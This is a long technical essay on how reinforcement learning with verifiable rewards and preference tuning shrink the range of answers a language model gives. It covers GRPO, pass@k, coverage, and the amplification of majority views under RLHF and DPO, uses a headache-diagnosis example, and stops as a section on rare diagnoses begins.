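GRPO and similar algorithms are *on-policy*, meaning that they learn only from answers the model itself writes during training. GRPO gives each answer in a group of G the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

where r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. If all G answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, every advantage is 0, and the reward has no effect on the update.

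Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, prove that only a group with both right and wrong answers provides a signal. If the model solves a problem with probability p per sample, the chance of such a group is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

which is highest at p = 1/2 and close to Gp when p is small. With groups of eight, a problem that the model solves half the time provides a signal in 99% of groups. At a success rate of one in a million, about one group in 125,000 does. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this as one of two fundamental limitations of RLVR, the other being that a reward for the final answer doesn't show which steps were good. A rare success does carry a lot of weight when it finally comes. One right answer among eight gets an advantage of about 2.6, against −0.4 for each wrong one.

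The model can also lose a rare answer before training reinforces it. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains that when all the sampled answers in a group are wrong, training on that group does not reinforce them. The damage comes largely from other prompts, whose updates change weights that all prompts share. At a success rate of 0.002, 98.4% of eight-sample groups contain no correct answer, so the prompt's own samples do little to counteract this drift. Zhou therefore expected the model to lose problems that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but often enough to have a fair chance of success in 256 samples. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, the model did lose such problems under GRPO.

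For each problem, Zhou's remedy first samples eight answers from the base model. If none is right, training ignores the reward on that problem and only penalises divergence from the base model. The method scored higher than ordinary GRPO on both single-attempt accuracy and pass@256. By design, it can only preserve answers that the base model already gives.

### The coverage principle

If training can only amplify what the model samples, its success depends on what the model covers at the start. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues prove a precise version of this for *best-of-N* sampling, in which a developer draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Up to a constant factor in the number of samples, best-of-N comes close to the target's reward if and only if Cov_N is small. Cov_N is the share of the target's answers that are at least N times less likely under the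 model than under the target.

The reason is clearest when each problem has one correct answer, which the target always gives. If the model gives that answer with probability s, the ratio is 1/s, so Cov_N is the share of problems on which s is at most 1/N. On those problems, N samples all fail more than a third of the time (for N of 10 or more). On every other problem, 5N samples all fail less than 1% of the time. But when a checker accepts several answers, a model can succeed at best-of-N while missing some of them, so its success doesn't show that it covers everything an expert would say.

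The case is less complete for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues state only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary for methods such as GRPO. Coverage is not always sufficient, since after GRPO training Zhou's model failed on some problems that the base model could solve within 256 samples.

Developers usually judge a pretrained model by its cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability it assigns to real text. For whole answers, cross-entropy equals the forward KL from the data to the model plus a constant that depends only on the data. The KL bound from the first section is uninformative for long answers. For example, a divergence of 10 nats and a tolerated error of 0.1 give a bound of about e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, samples. In Chen and colleagues' graph-reasoning experiments, the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to length, but coverage hardly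 changed and best-of-N still worked.

The coverage principle is that next-token prediction reaches good coverage with less data than it needs to reach a low cross-entropy. Every training answer that a model makes N times too improbable lowers the log-likelihood, which training maximises, by log N. The best-fitting model therefore can't have many such answers, but it can have a few, which are enough to make the cross-entropy very high.

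For example, suppose that one in 1,000 doctors' replies names a tumour and that a developer collects 500 replies as training data. There is a 61% chance that none of them names a tumour. If so, a model that fits the data perfectly gives the diagnosis zero probability. The KL divergence from the doctors to the model is then infinite, yet Cov_N is 0.001 for every N. Chen and colleagues call this *missing mass* and exclude it from their guarantee. That is reasonable for predicting average performance, but it means the guarantee doesn't cover answers such as rare diagnoses.

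### More problems lost than gained

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning stays within the base model's reach comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, often allowing hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version.

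The table follows Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training, with scores on competition problems that were not in the training set.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved in 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently outperform trained models at large k, but some of their own results contradict this. They also trained this model with five other algorithms. At k = 256, three of the six trained models slightly beat the base model on these problems, and all six did on the easier MATH500 benchmark. The clear decline came with longer training.

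Changing other settings did not close the gap. Using groups of 32 answers instead of 8 helped slightly. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Raising the sampling temperature until the trained model's output was as random as the base model's didn't close the gap either.

On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a high average probability per token. Yue and colleagues conclude from this that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model's distribution. This second argument is weak because they checked only two problems and because a high probability per token doesn't make a whole solution likely. At a perplexity of 1.2 (an average probability of about 0.83 per token),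 a solution of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹. Perplexity doesn't measure the total probability of all correct solutions, which is what matters for training.

In the October 2026 revision of *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues compared each starting model with its trained version, problem by problem. They call a problem *preserved* if both models solve it at least once within the sampling budget, *expansion* if only the trained model does, *shrinkage* if only the starting model does, and *out of support* if neither does. The budget was 8,192 samples for each mathematics problem and 2,048 for each problem in science, programming, logic and factual knowledge. Models with 14 billion parameters got half as many samples.

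| Trained model | Preserved | Expansion | Shrinkage | Out of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

ProRL is the most interesting case because its developers at NVIDIA had argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Their recipe includes a KL penalty and regular resets of the reference model. Compared with its starting model, ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 problems, 39 of them outside mathematics, and lost 175. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem about once in 8,192 samples can easily solve it in one test and miss it in another. But chance alone would have produced about as many gains as losses.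 On AIME 2024, the earlier ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 83.3% of the problems within 8,192 samples, while its starting model solved 93.3%, a difference of three problems.

The same training made the model far more likely to answer correctly on a single attempt. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL was right in 96% of single attempts and its starting model in 12%, although both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL was right in 28% of single attempts and its starting model in 4%, but with 1,024 attempts per puzzle, ProRL solved only 30% of them and the starting model 40%. The usual warning sign that a model is losing variety is that its choice of individual tokens becomes less random. On the mathematics benchmarks, ProRL's token choices became more random on average even as its final answers became less varied, so this sign would not have revealed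 the loss.

Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with each. With 256 samples per problem, DAPO lost more problems than it gained on four of six benchmarks, while fine-tuning had no net loss on any. On OlympiadBench, fine-tuning gained 49 problems and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%).

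Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning outperformed its base model at every k. Imitation can add answers that on-policy training misses, because the training text contains solutions the model would hardly ever write itself.

### Training that reached new problems

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) got a model to solve a type of problem it had always failed. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for it so that no model could have seen solutions in that language. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept exactly the robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and training it with ordinary GRPO brought no improvement.

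Sun and colleagues then used a denser reward, scoring each program by the share of test cases it passed. This distinguishes a nearly correct program from one that passes few or no tests. Training on this reward alone stopped helping after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test, so they used it only as a warm-up before switching to rewarding fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Accuracy then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole family.

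The warm-up only had to raise the model's success rate on the puzzles from practically zero to low. Each training step sampled 768 programs, so a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 35 correct programs over 450 steps.

Starting with easier problems also worked, but only with the right kind. Practice on puzzles about matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target family, while practice on equally difficult puzzles that treat the colours as binary numbers did not. On a harder family, even the denser reward failed. Partial scores rose a little and then stalled without a single complete solution. In a separate experiment, a model trained to write programs that simulate bouncing balls could combine skills it had practised separately, with 60% to 70% of programs fully correct. It stayed near zero on cases that required a new kind of solution.

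In June 2026, Cai and colleagues published a curriculum that changed several things at once. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 samples per training problem to find the problems that the model solved rarely or never. They fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions that a teacher model had written for such problems, and then ran GRPO. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

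The starting models left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 samples, counting each model's failures separately. The curriculum made 226 of them solvable. But the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, which implies that the models no longer solved 38 problems they had solved before.

For one model, the first round of reinforcement learning used only problems that the model had never solved, and the easy ones returned in the third round, so the method does not simply put easier problems first, despite its name. The teacher's solutions could account for much of the gain, but we can't tell how much, because Cai and colleagues compared only the starting models, ordinary RLVR and the complete method.

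Their starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt, whereas Wu and colleagues measured 31% for a distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters. If many of the early answers were unfinished or in the wrong format, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish and format them correctly. Format can lower scores in such tests. On some puzzles, ProRL's starting model often gave usable answers in a form that the checker rejected, so Wu and colleagues had to clarify their prompts and accept more answer formats.

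These results refute the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what its base model solves at large k. They are still consistent with the mechanism behind that claim, because in each case the model received a useful signal from partial credit, related puzzles or a teacher before it first sampled a complete solution. The limit therefore applies to training in which the only feedback is pass or fail and nothing outside the model's own samples helps it reach its first success.

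For the patient with headaches, partial credit might go to a reply that asks whether the pain gets worse when lying down. Whoever designs that reward must know that the question matters. Designing a denser reward therefore takes some of the expertise that the proxy raters lacked.

### What pass@k can show

Yue and colleagues estimate pass@k by drawing n answers to a problem, with n at least k, and counting the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of k of these answers includes a correct one:

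$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

At k = n, the estimate is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise. A single correct answer can therefore change the right-hand end of a pass@k curve, which is the part in dispute.

Some of those successes may be lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one within 256 attempts and a 99.97% chance within 8,192. Models don't guess uniformly, but a model with more varied answers will hit the right number by accident more often. ProRL's starting model gave much more varied answers on AIME 2024 than ProRL did, so lucky guesses probably favour the starting model, which makes the comparison of 93.3% with 83.3% less convincing.

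Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions, though with smaller budgets than 8,192, to AIME problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for five of six such problems, and the trained model for four of six. On grade-school arithmetic, the base model had one for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found the same crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole effect, but it could explain part of it at the largest budgets. Wu and colleagues cite work that counts an answer only when the reasoning is also correct, and RLVR looks better by that measure.

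Whether an ability counts as new also depends on the number of attempts allowed. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles with 20 vertices, ProRL's starting model solved none at the first attempt, 25% within 128 attempts, 41% within 1,024 and 90% within 4,096. A test that stopped at 128 attempts would have suggested that ProRL created an ability the starting model mostly had already.

The same caution applies to the Manufactoria puzzles. If they were all equally hard, the starting model's 12,800 failures in a row would still be compatible with a success rate of about one in 4,300. Nobody has shown that the model could not solve them, but the failure of ordinary GRPO suggests that any chance the model had was too small for training to use.

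A more basic limitation of pass@k for measuring coverage gaps is that it registers only whether some accepted answer appears. If a checker accepted all four diagnoses for the headache prompt, a model that always answered "tension headache" would get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues count a problem as lost only when the trained model no longer produces any accepted answer, so counting individual answers would probably show more losses, at least on open questions.

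### From small models to the strongest ones

All these before-and-after comparisons used fairly small models. The largest had 32 billion parameters in the study by Yue and colleagues and 14 billion in the table from Wu and colleagues. Sun and colleagues worked mainly with models of 4 billion parameters. The 14-billion models lost fewer problems than the smaller ones, but they also had different training recipes and smaller sampling budgets, so their size may not be the reason.

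Larger models probably cover more correct answers before reinforcement learning starts, which would give it a signal on more problems. Leading developers also combine it with fine-tuning and distillation, as in the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, so their models get the kind of outside help that expanded coverage in the smaller experiments. A limit measured in one round of pass-or-fail training on a small model is therefore weak evidence about what such a pipeline can achieve.

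Solving a very hard problem doesn't show that a leading model gained the ability from reinforcement learning. To find out, researchers would need the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, which developers of leading models rarely release. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee broad coverage. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, produced few distinct Python solutions.

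## Minority answers

Well-informed people disagree on some questions, including many about politics, ethics and family life. Suppose the patient with morning headaches has a normal examination, and 60% of neurologists would order a brain scan straight away while 40% would wait two weeks. They agree on the facts but disagree about whether the small risk of missing a tumour outweighs the cost and worry of a scan. The expert target for this prompt gives 0.6 to scanning and 0.4 to waiting, so a model that never suggests waiting has a coverage gap of 0.4. On such questions, preference tuning can remove an answer even when the raters are experts and the reward model fits their choices perfectly.

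### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

If 60% of raters prefer the scan, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or ln 1.5, which is about 0.41 points. By the closed-form optimum, the odds become

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{scan})}{\pi^*(\text{wait})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{scan})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{wait})}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimum at β = 1 recommends a scan 60% of the time, as the raters do. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model recommends a scan 98% of the time. The table shows how often the optimum gives the minority's answer with this reference model.

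| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 49% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 60/40 | 40% | 1.7% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶% |
| 80/20 | 20% | 0.0001% | 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result. If a share p(y) of raters prefers answer y, the optimum for both RLHF and DPO is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

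They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. The result extends to more than two answers if the preferences follow the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry to rankings. In one of their examples, the question is how best to reduce income inequality, and four policies have support of 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reference model gives each policy equally often, the optimal model at β = 0.1 gives the most popular one more than 99.99% of the time.

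Raising β to 1 would restore the split here, but a low β also removes bad answers. If raters reject a careless reply nine times out of ten, the optimum still gives that reply 10% of the time at β = 1, but almost never at β = 0.1. The objective can't distinguish a 90/10 verdict on quality from a 90/10 division of opinion.

### Matching the raters' preferences

Even at β = 1, the optimum reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model is evenly split between the two answers. If the reference model already recommends a scan 90% of the time, the optimum does so 93% of the time. If it recommends waiting 90% of the time, the optimum recommends a scan only 14% of the time, even though most raters prefer a scan. In the extreme case, when the reference model gives one of two answers almost no probability, the trained model does too, whatever the raters think. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024)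 call this *preference collapse* in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, and show that replacing the KL penalty with another divergence of the same general family does not remove the bias.

Their remedy is to find a regulariser R that makes the optimum match the raters. For a single prompt, the problem is to maximise

$$\sum_i \pi_i\big[r_i+R(\pi_i)\big]$$

over probabilities that add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) must be the same for every answer. A policy that matches the raters has π_i proportional to e^{r_i}, so r_i equals ln π_i plus a constant. Substituting this gives a differential equation for R:

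$$R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)=-\ln\pi+\text{constant}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad R(\pi)=-\ln\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The last two terms add only constants to the objective, so the regulariser is in effect −ln π. Its average is the policy's entropy, and its weight must be exactly 1. The objective then doesn't depend on the reference model, and the optimal policy gives the scan 60% of the time from any starting point.

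Without a reference model, however, only the reward keeps the output in readable English. If there are 10²⁰ nonsensical strings for every sensible reply, nonsense must score 46 points lower to limit it to half of the total probability. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model, this way, its perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. They therefore use −ln π only for replies whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. In theory, this method still matches the raters' preferences among the replies above the threshold.

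The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At most three whole replies can each have a probability of at least 0.3, so the guarantee would cover very little if the threshold applied to whole replies, as the paper defines it. The training code may apply the threshold to each token instead, but the theorem is about whole replies and would not cover that.

Xiao and colleagues measured success by sampling two replies to each test prompt and calculating the KL divergence between the trained model's relative preference for them and the reward model's. At β = 1, replacing the usual penalty with the new method reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.17 to 0.89 for OPT-1.3B. At β = 0.1, the OPT-1.3B figure fell from 1.16 to 0.68, but the method divides the rewards by β before matching them, so even a perfect match at that setting would turn a 60/40 split into 98/2.

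These results are weak evidence about minority opinions because the measure compares two particular wordings. A long reply can be a million times less likely than a short one that expresses the same view. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain why their reference models usually gave nearly all the relative probability to one reply of a pair. The method was meant to encourage varied answers, but the Llama model's entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Its average reply grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

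### Splitting the KL penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but reduce its influence. The reverse KL is the difference between two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})-H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is large when the model writes text that the reference model considers unlikely. The second term, H(π), is the model's entropy. Ordinary training gives both the same weight, β. *Soft Preference Learning* (SPL) gives the entropy its own weight, α:

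$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p(y)^{1/\alpha}$$

This is the usual objective with the entropy bonus described earlier, at a weight of α − β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the bonus is nine times as large as the KL penalty, far larger than the bonuses that reinforcement learning normally uses. The raters' split then enters the optimum unchanged, and the reference model has only a weak pull. For a 60/40 split, the optimum recommends a scan this often:

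| Objective | Even reference model | Reference 90/10 for scan | Reference 90/10 for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 60% | 93% | 14% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 98% | 99.8% | 87% |
| Entropy only, weight 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| SPL, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 65% | 55% |

SPL also has a version that needs no reward model. It replaces the difference inside the DPO loss with

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

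At the optimum, the DPO model's probability for each whole reply is raised to the power β/α and rescaled. Slocum and colleagues call α/β a *global temperature*. The temperature setting that users normally adjust flattens each token's distribution separately, so a long reply has many chances to go wrong. A global temperature keeps whole replies in the same order of probability.

The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on a standard set of human comparisons, with 16 replies sampled for each of 500 prompts. Each of three quality measures was plotted against each of three diversity measures. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature scaling on all nine plots. On six, it also beat DPO combined with truncation methods such as top-p sampling.

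The extra variety helped with hard problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest group of school arithmetic problems, SPL with a global temperature of 1.1 solved 58% within 128 attempts, compared with 49% for DPO and 54% for DPO at an ordinary temperature of 1.1. On problems of medium difficulty, DPO did better than SPL at every number of attempts, solving 85% within 128 attempts compared with SPL's 81%.

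Proportional representation was harder to achieve. At β = 0.1 it requires a global temperature of 10, but Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best well below that, because quality declined as α rose. They also generated 32 responses to each of 60 political statements and had a language model rate how much each response agreed with the statement. At a global temperature of 2, SPL's ratings varied more than DPO's, and its text was more coherent than DPO's at an ordinary temperature of 1.4. They did not compare the ratings with any population's opinions, so the experiment doesn't show whether this wider range of views was representative.

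### Training a model towards one side

A model that always recommends a scan could still explain the case for waiting when a doctor asks for it. Dierking and colleagues tested whether the one-sided training described earlier affects this ability as well as the model's default. Their 2,953 questions come from the CDEval dataset and cover six cultural dimensions. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and the two options express opposite ends of a dimension. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, then tested both copies on unseen questions, including all those about work and family.

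*Default collapse* means that the model's ordinary answers concentrate on the trained side. In the steerability test, the model was told to follow one side, described as a principle, without exception, and then to do the same for the other side. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose correctly both times. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1 over the twelve runs before supervised fine-tuning, after it, and after a repair described below.

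| Share of unseen questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when instructed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Fine-tuned models chose the trained side by default on nearly all questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, while steerability declined more gradually. The difference was clearest with DPO. With GPT-4.1 mini, default answers became almost entirely one-sided at every penalty tested, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.) A fairly strong penalty can therefore leave a model that is one-sided by default but can still be steered to the other side.

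With RLHF, the default became more one-sided as the penalty β shrank. Llama-3.1 chose the trained side on 52% of questions at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.05 and 92% at β = 0.001. Dierking and colleagues also added disagreement by reversing the preference on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. At β = 0.001, the default showed the same collapse with 25% reversed as with unanimous data, at 93%, and was still 70% with 45% reversed.

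The amplification depends on the reward gap the reward model learns, which may not match the raters' split. A perfect fit to a 75/25 split gives a gap of ln 3, or 1.1 points, but the median gaps were only 0.03 to 0.26 points, perhaps because each reward model trained for just six or seven steps. At β = 0.1, such gaps change the odds by a factor of 1.3 to 13, compared with the 59,000 that the formula predicts for a perfect fit. At β = 0.001, even the smallest of these gaps multiplies the odds by about 10¹³.

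The multiple-choice results for RLHF call for some caution. At β = 0.1, the final models gave the two answer letters only 13% of the next-token probability, so the test reflects a small part of what they would write. The training objective compared only the relative probabilities of the two options, so both could lose probability to other text, which may explain the low figure.

Steerability declined more slowly when the models answered in their own words. A language model rated these answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28 for following an instruction to take a side. After fine-tuning, it scored 5.12 when told to take the untrained side, so it still leaned toward that side on average. In the RLHF runs, longer training made free-form answers less steerable. A weaker penalty reduced steerability on the multiple-choice tests but not in free-form answers,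 where the final score was 4.31 at β = 0.1 and 5.38 at β = 0.001.

### Whether the model can't or won't

When a model ignores an instruction, it may be unable to tell which answer fits, or it may know and still choose another. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues gave the models a principle and two options and asked only which option matched the principle. The models failed this recognition test on most of the questions where steering also failed. On a smaller number, they recognised the right option but didn't choose it when told to.

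They then trained the fully collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. Recognition and steerability both recovered, while most of the trained default remained (see the last column of the table above). In free-form answers, steerability rose to 6.63, above its original level. But after this training, only 21% of the free-form answers were still valid in one of the twelve runs, and in another the model chose the trained side by default on just 35% of questions.

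The quick recovery suggests that one-sided training had not erased the knowledge, and so do the recognition scores. Random guessing would get both sides right on 25% of questions, so a score of 11% means that the model often picked the trained option even when asked which one matched the opposite principle. It may have learned to choose that option whatever the question, which would lower both recognition and steerability. Recognition training, in which each option is correct half the time, would break the habit. Dierking and colleagues warn that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, and that the joint recovery does not prove that lost recognition causes lost steerability.

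Their smaller experiment with survey questions fits the "can't" explanation less well. It used political questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree. Before training, Llama-3.1 could be steered to both positions on 46% of questions but recognised both on only 13%. After training towards one group, steerability fell to 31% while recognition rose to 33%. Recognition training, which is practice at matching answers to perspectives, then raised steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%. This training helped in both experiments, even though the two abilities did not always decline together.

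### Choosing how often each perspective appears

Recognition training leaves the one-sided default in place. To change the default, Dierking and colleagues add a penalty that depends on perspectives instead of individual replies. A developer chooses a target q, such as 60% for scanning and 40% for waiting. If p_π(s) is the total probability of all replies that express perspective s, the objective is

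$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\|q)$$

At the optimum, the replies within each perspective keep the relative probabilities that ordinary RLHF would give them. Only the shares of the perspectives change:

$$p^*(s)\propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\;q(s)^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}$$

For the scan, with an even reference model, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, this raises the share of answers that recommend waiting from 1.7% to 32%. If β then shrinks towards zero, the share falls only to 31%, while under ordinary RLHF it would vanish. The protection depends on λ, and with λ = 0.1 the share would fall to about 1%. Because the penalty counts perspectives, a view does not gain a larger share just because it can be worded in more ways, which can happen with MARA.

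The practical version, *stance-distribution matching* (SDM), uses a language model to decide which prompts involve the chosen dimension and to place each answer on a seven-point scale. Estimating the shares for each prompt would take many samples, so SDM compares the target with the answers to all relevant prompts combined. A model can meet this pooled target by always recommending a scan to some patients and always recommending waiting to others. Dierking and colleagues consider a pooled target arguably more natural, since users see the model's answers to many questions. However, it does not ensure that both views are available on any particular question.

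They tested SDM in two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rewarding one side of one dimension and setting a balanced target for another. In the first run, the rewarded side's share of default answers rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence between the stances on the other dimension and their target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the share rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because fewer answers were neutral. SDM can therefore move a default towards a chosen mixture during reward training, at least as measured by the judge that also guided the training. The experiments did not test whether the models stayed steerable.

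### Whether a model should reproduce the split

These methods let a developer choose a mixture of views, but people disagree about whether a model should have one. Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model should ideally reflect the range of views in the population, because a model that nearly always gives the majority's view may reinforce that view. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The right choice may depend on whether customers split 90/10 or 20/80, and a model that exaggerates the majority would mislead the chain.

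However, a proportional model picks each user's answer by chance. Two patients with identical symptoms could receive different advice, and neither would learn that neurologists disagree. A reply that stated the percentages would also serve the restaurant chain better than one dish drawn at random. Someone must also decide whose split to copy, since neurologists in another country might divide 30/70. Xiao and colleagues limit their goal to questions that have no single correct answer, so someone must first identify those questions.

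The alternative is to give one considered answer, so that patients with the same symptoms get the same advice and critics can examine the reasons for it. Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be useful when a model knows little about the user. But the majority answer produced by preference tuning is not a considered one. The model recommends a scan 98% of the time because of the value of β, and no one has weighed the arguments for waiting. A developer who wants a single answer needs a better reason for choosing it than a 60/40 vote.

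A steerable model leaves more of the decision to the user. In an example from Dierking and colleagues, an assistant may suggest a recipe with animal products by default but should change it if the user turns out to be vegan. They consider steerability necessary but not sufficient for serving people with different values, because users seldom say which principle should apply. A fully steerable model will also defend a mistaken view on request, which helps someone preparing for a debate but could harm someone seeking reassurance.

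For the scan, a reply that explains both options and what might favour each seems better than any of these policies alone. This is the Overton pluralism described earlier, and it doesn't depend on chance or on the patient knowing what to ask. It works less well when the model must act, such as by booking an appointment, or when the user wants a short recommendation. The model then needs a default, and steerability determines whether the user can change it.

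### When the minority is mistaken and when it knows more

Raters can split 60/40 on a question that has a right answer. If each of 101 raters independently had a 60% chance of finding it, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, so amplifying the majority view would remove mistakes. Slocum and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why quality fell at large values of α. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, about the rate expected if every comparison split people 75/25. They note that much of this disagreement is thought to be random noise, which a model that matched the split would reproduce.

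Now suppose the 40% are neurologists who know why the timing of the headache matters, and the 60% are students who don't. Amplification would then remove the correct answer. If instead all the raters are neurologists who weigh the risks differently, neither side is mistaken. The comparisons could be identical in all these cases, with a reward gap of ln 1.5, so no choice of α, β or λ can determine which case applies.

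A developer could test whether the disagreement is random noise by asking raters to judge the same pair twice. If it is noise, a rater will give the same verdict only 52% of the time, while a rater with a settled view will nearly always repeat it. To tell differences in knowledge from differences in values, the developer could tell both groups the relevant fact and see who changes sides, or follow similar patients and find out how many had tumours. These checks require several judgements per pair and a record of who made them, which a dataset with one anonymous label per comparison does not provide.

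## Rare diagnoses

Even an excellent specialist diagnoses a given rare disease in very few patients, but those few may be seriously harmed if nobody considers it. The missing answer is much less common here than on a question of values, where 40% of experts may support it. Medical researchers have tested many language models on patients with rare diseases, so we can see how often the models give the right diagnosis and how high they rank it.

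### First answers and longer lists

Researchers usually test a model by giving it the symptoms and findings of patients whose disease is known and asking it for a ranked list of possible diagnoses. They report how often the right disease comes first and how often it appears in the top five or ten.

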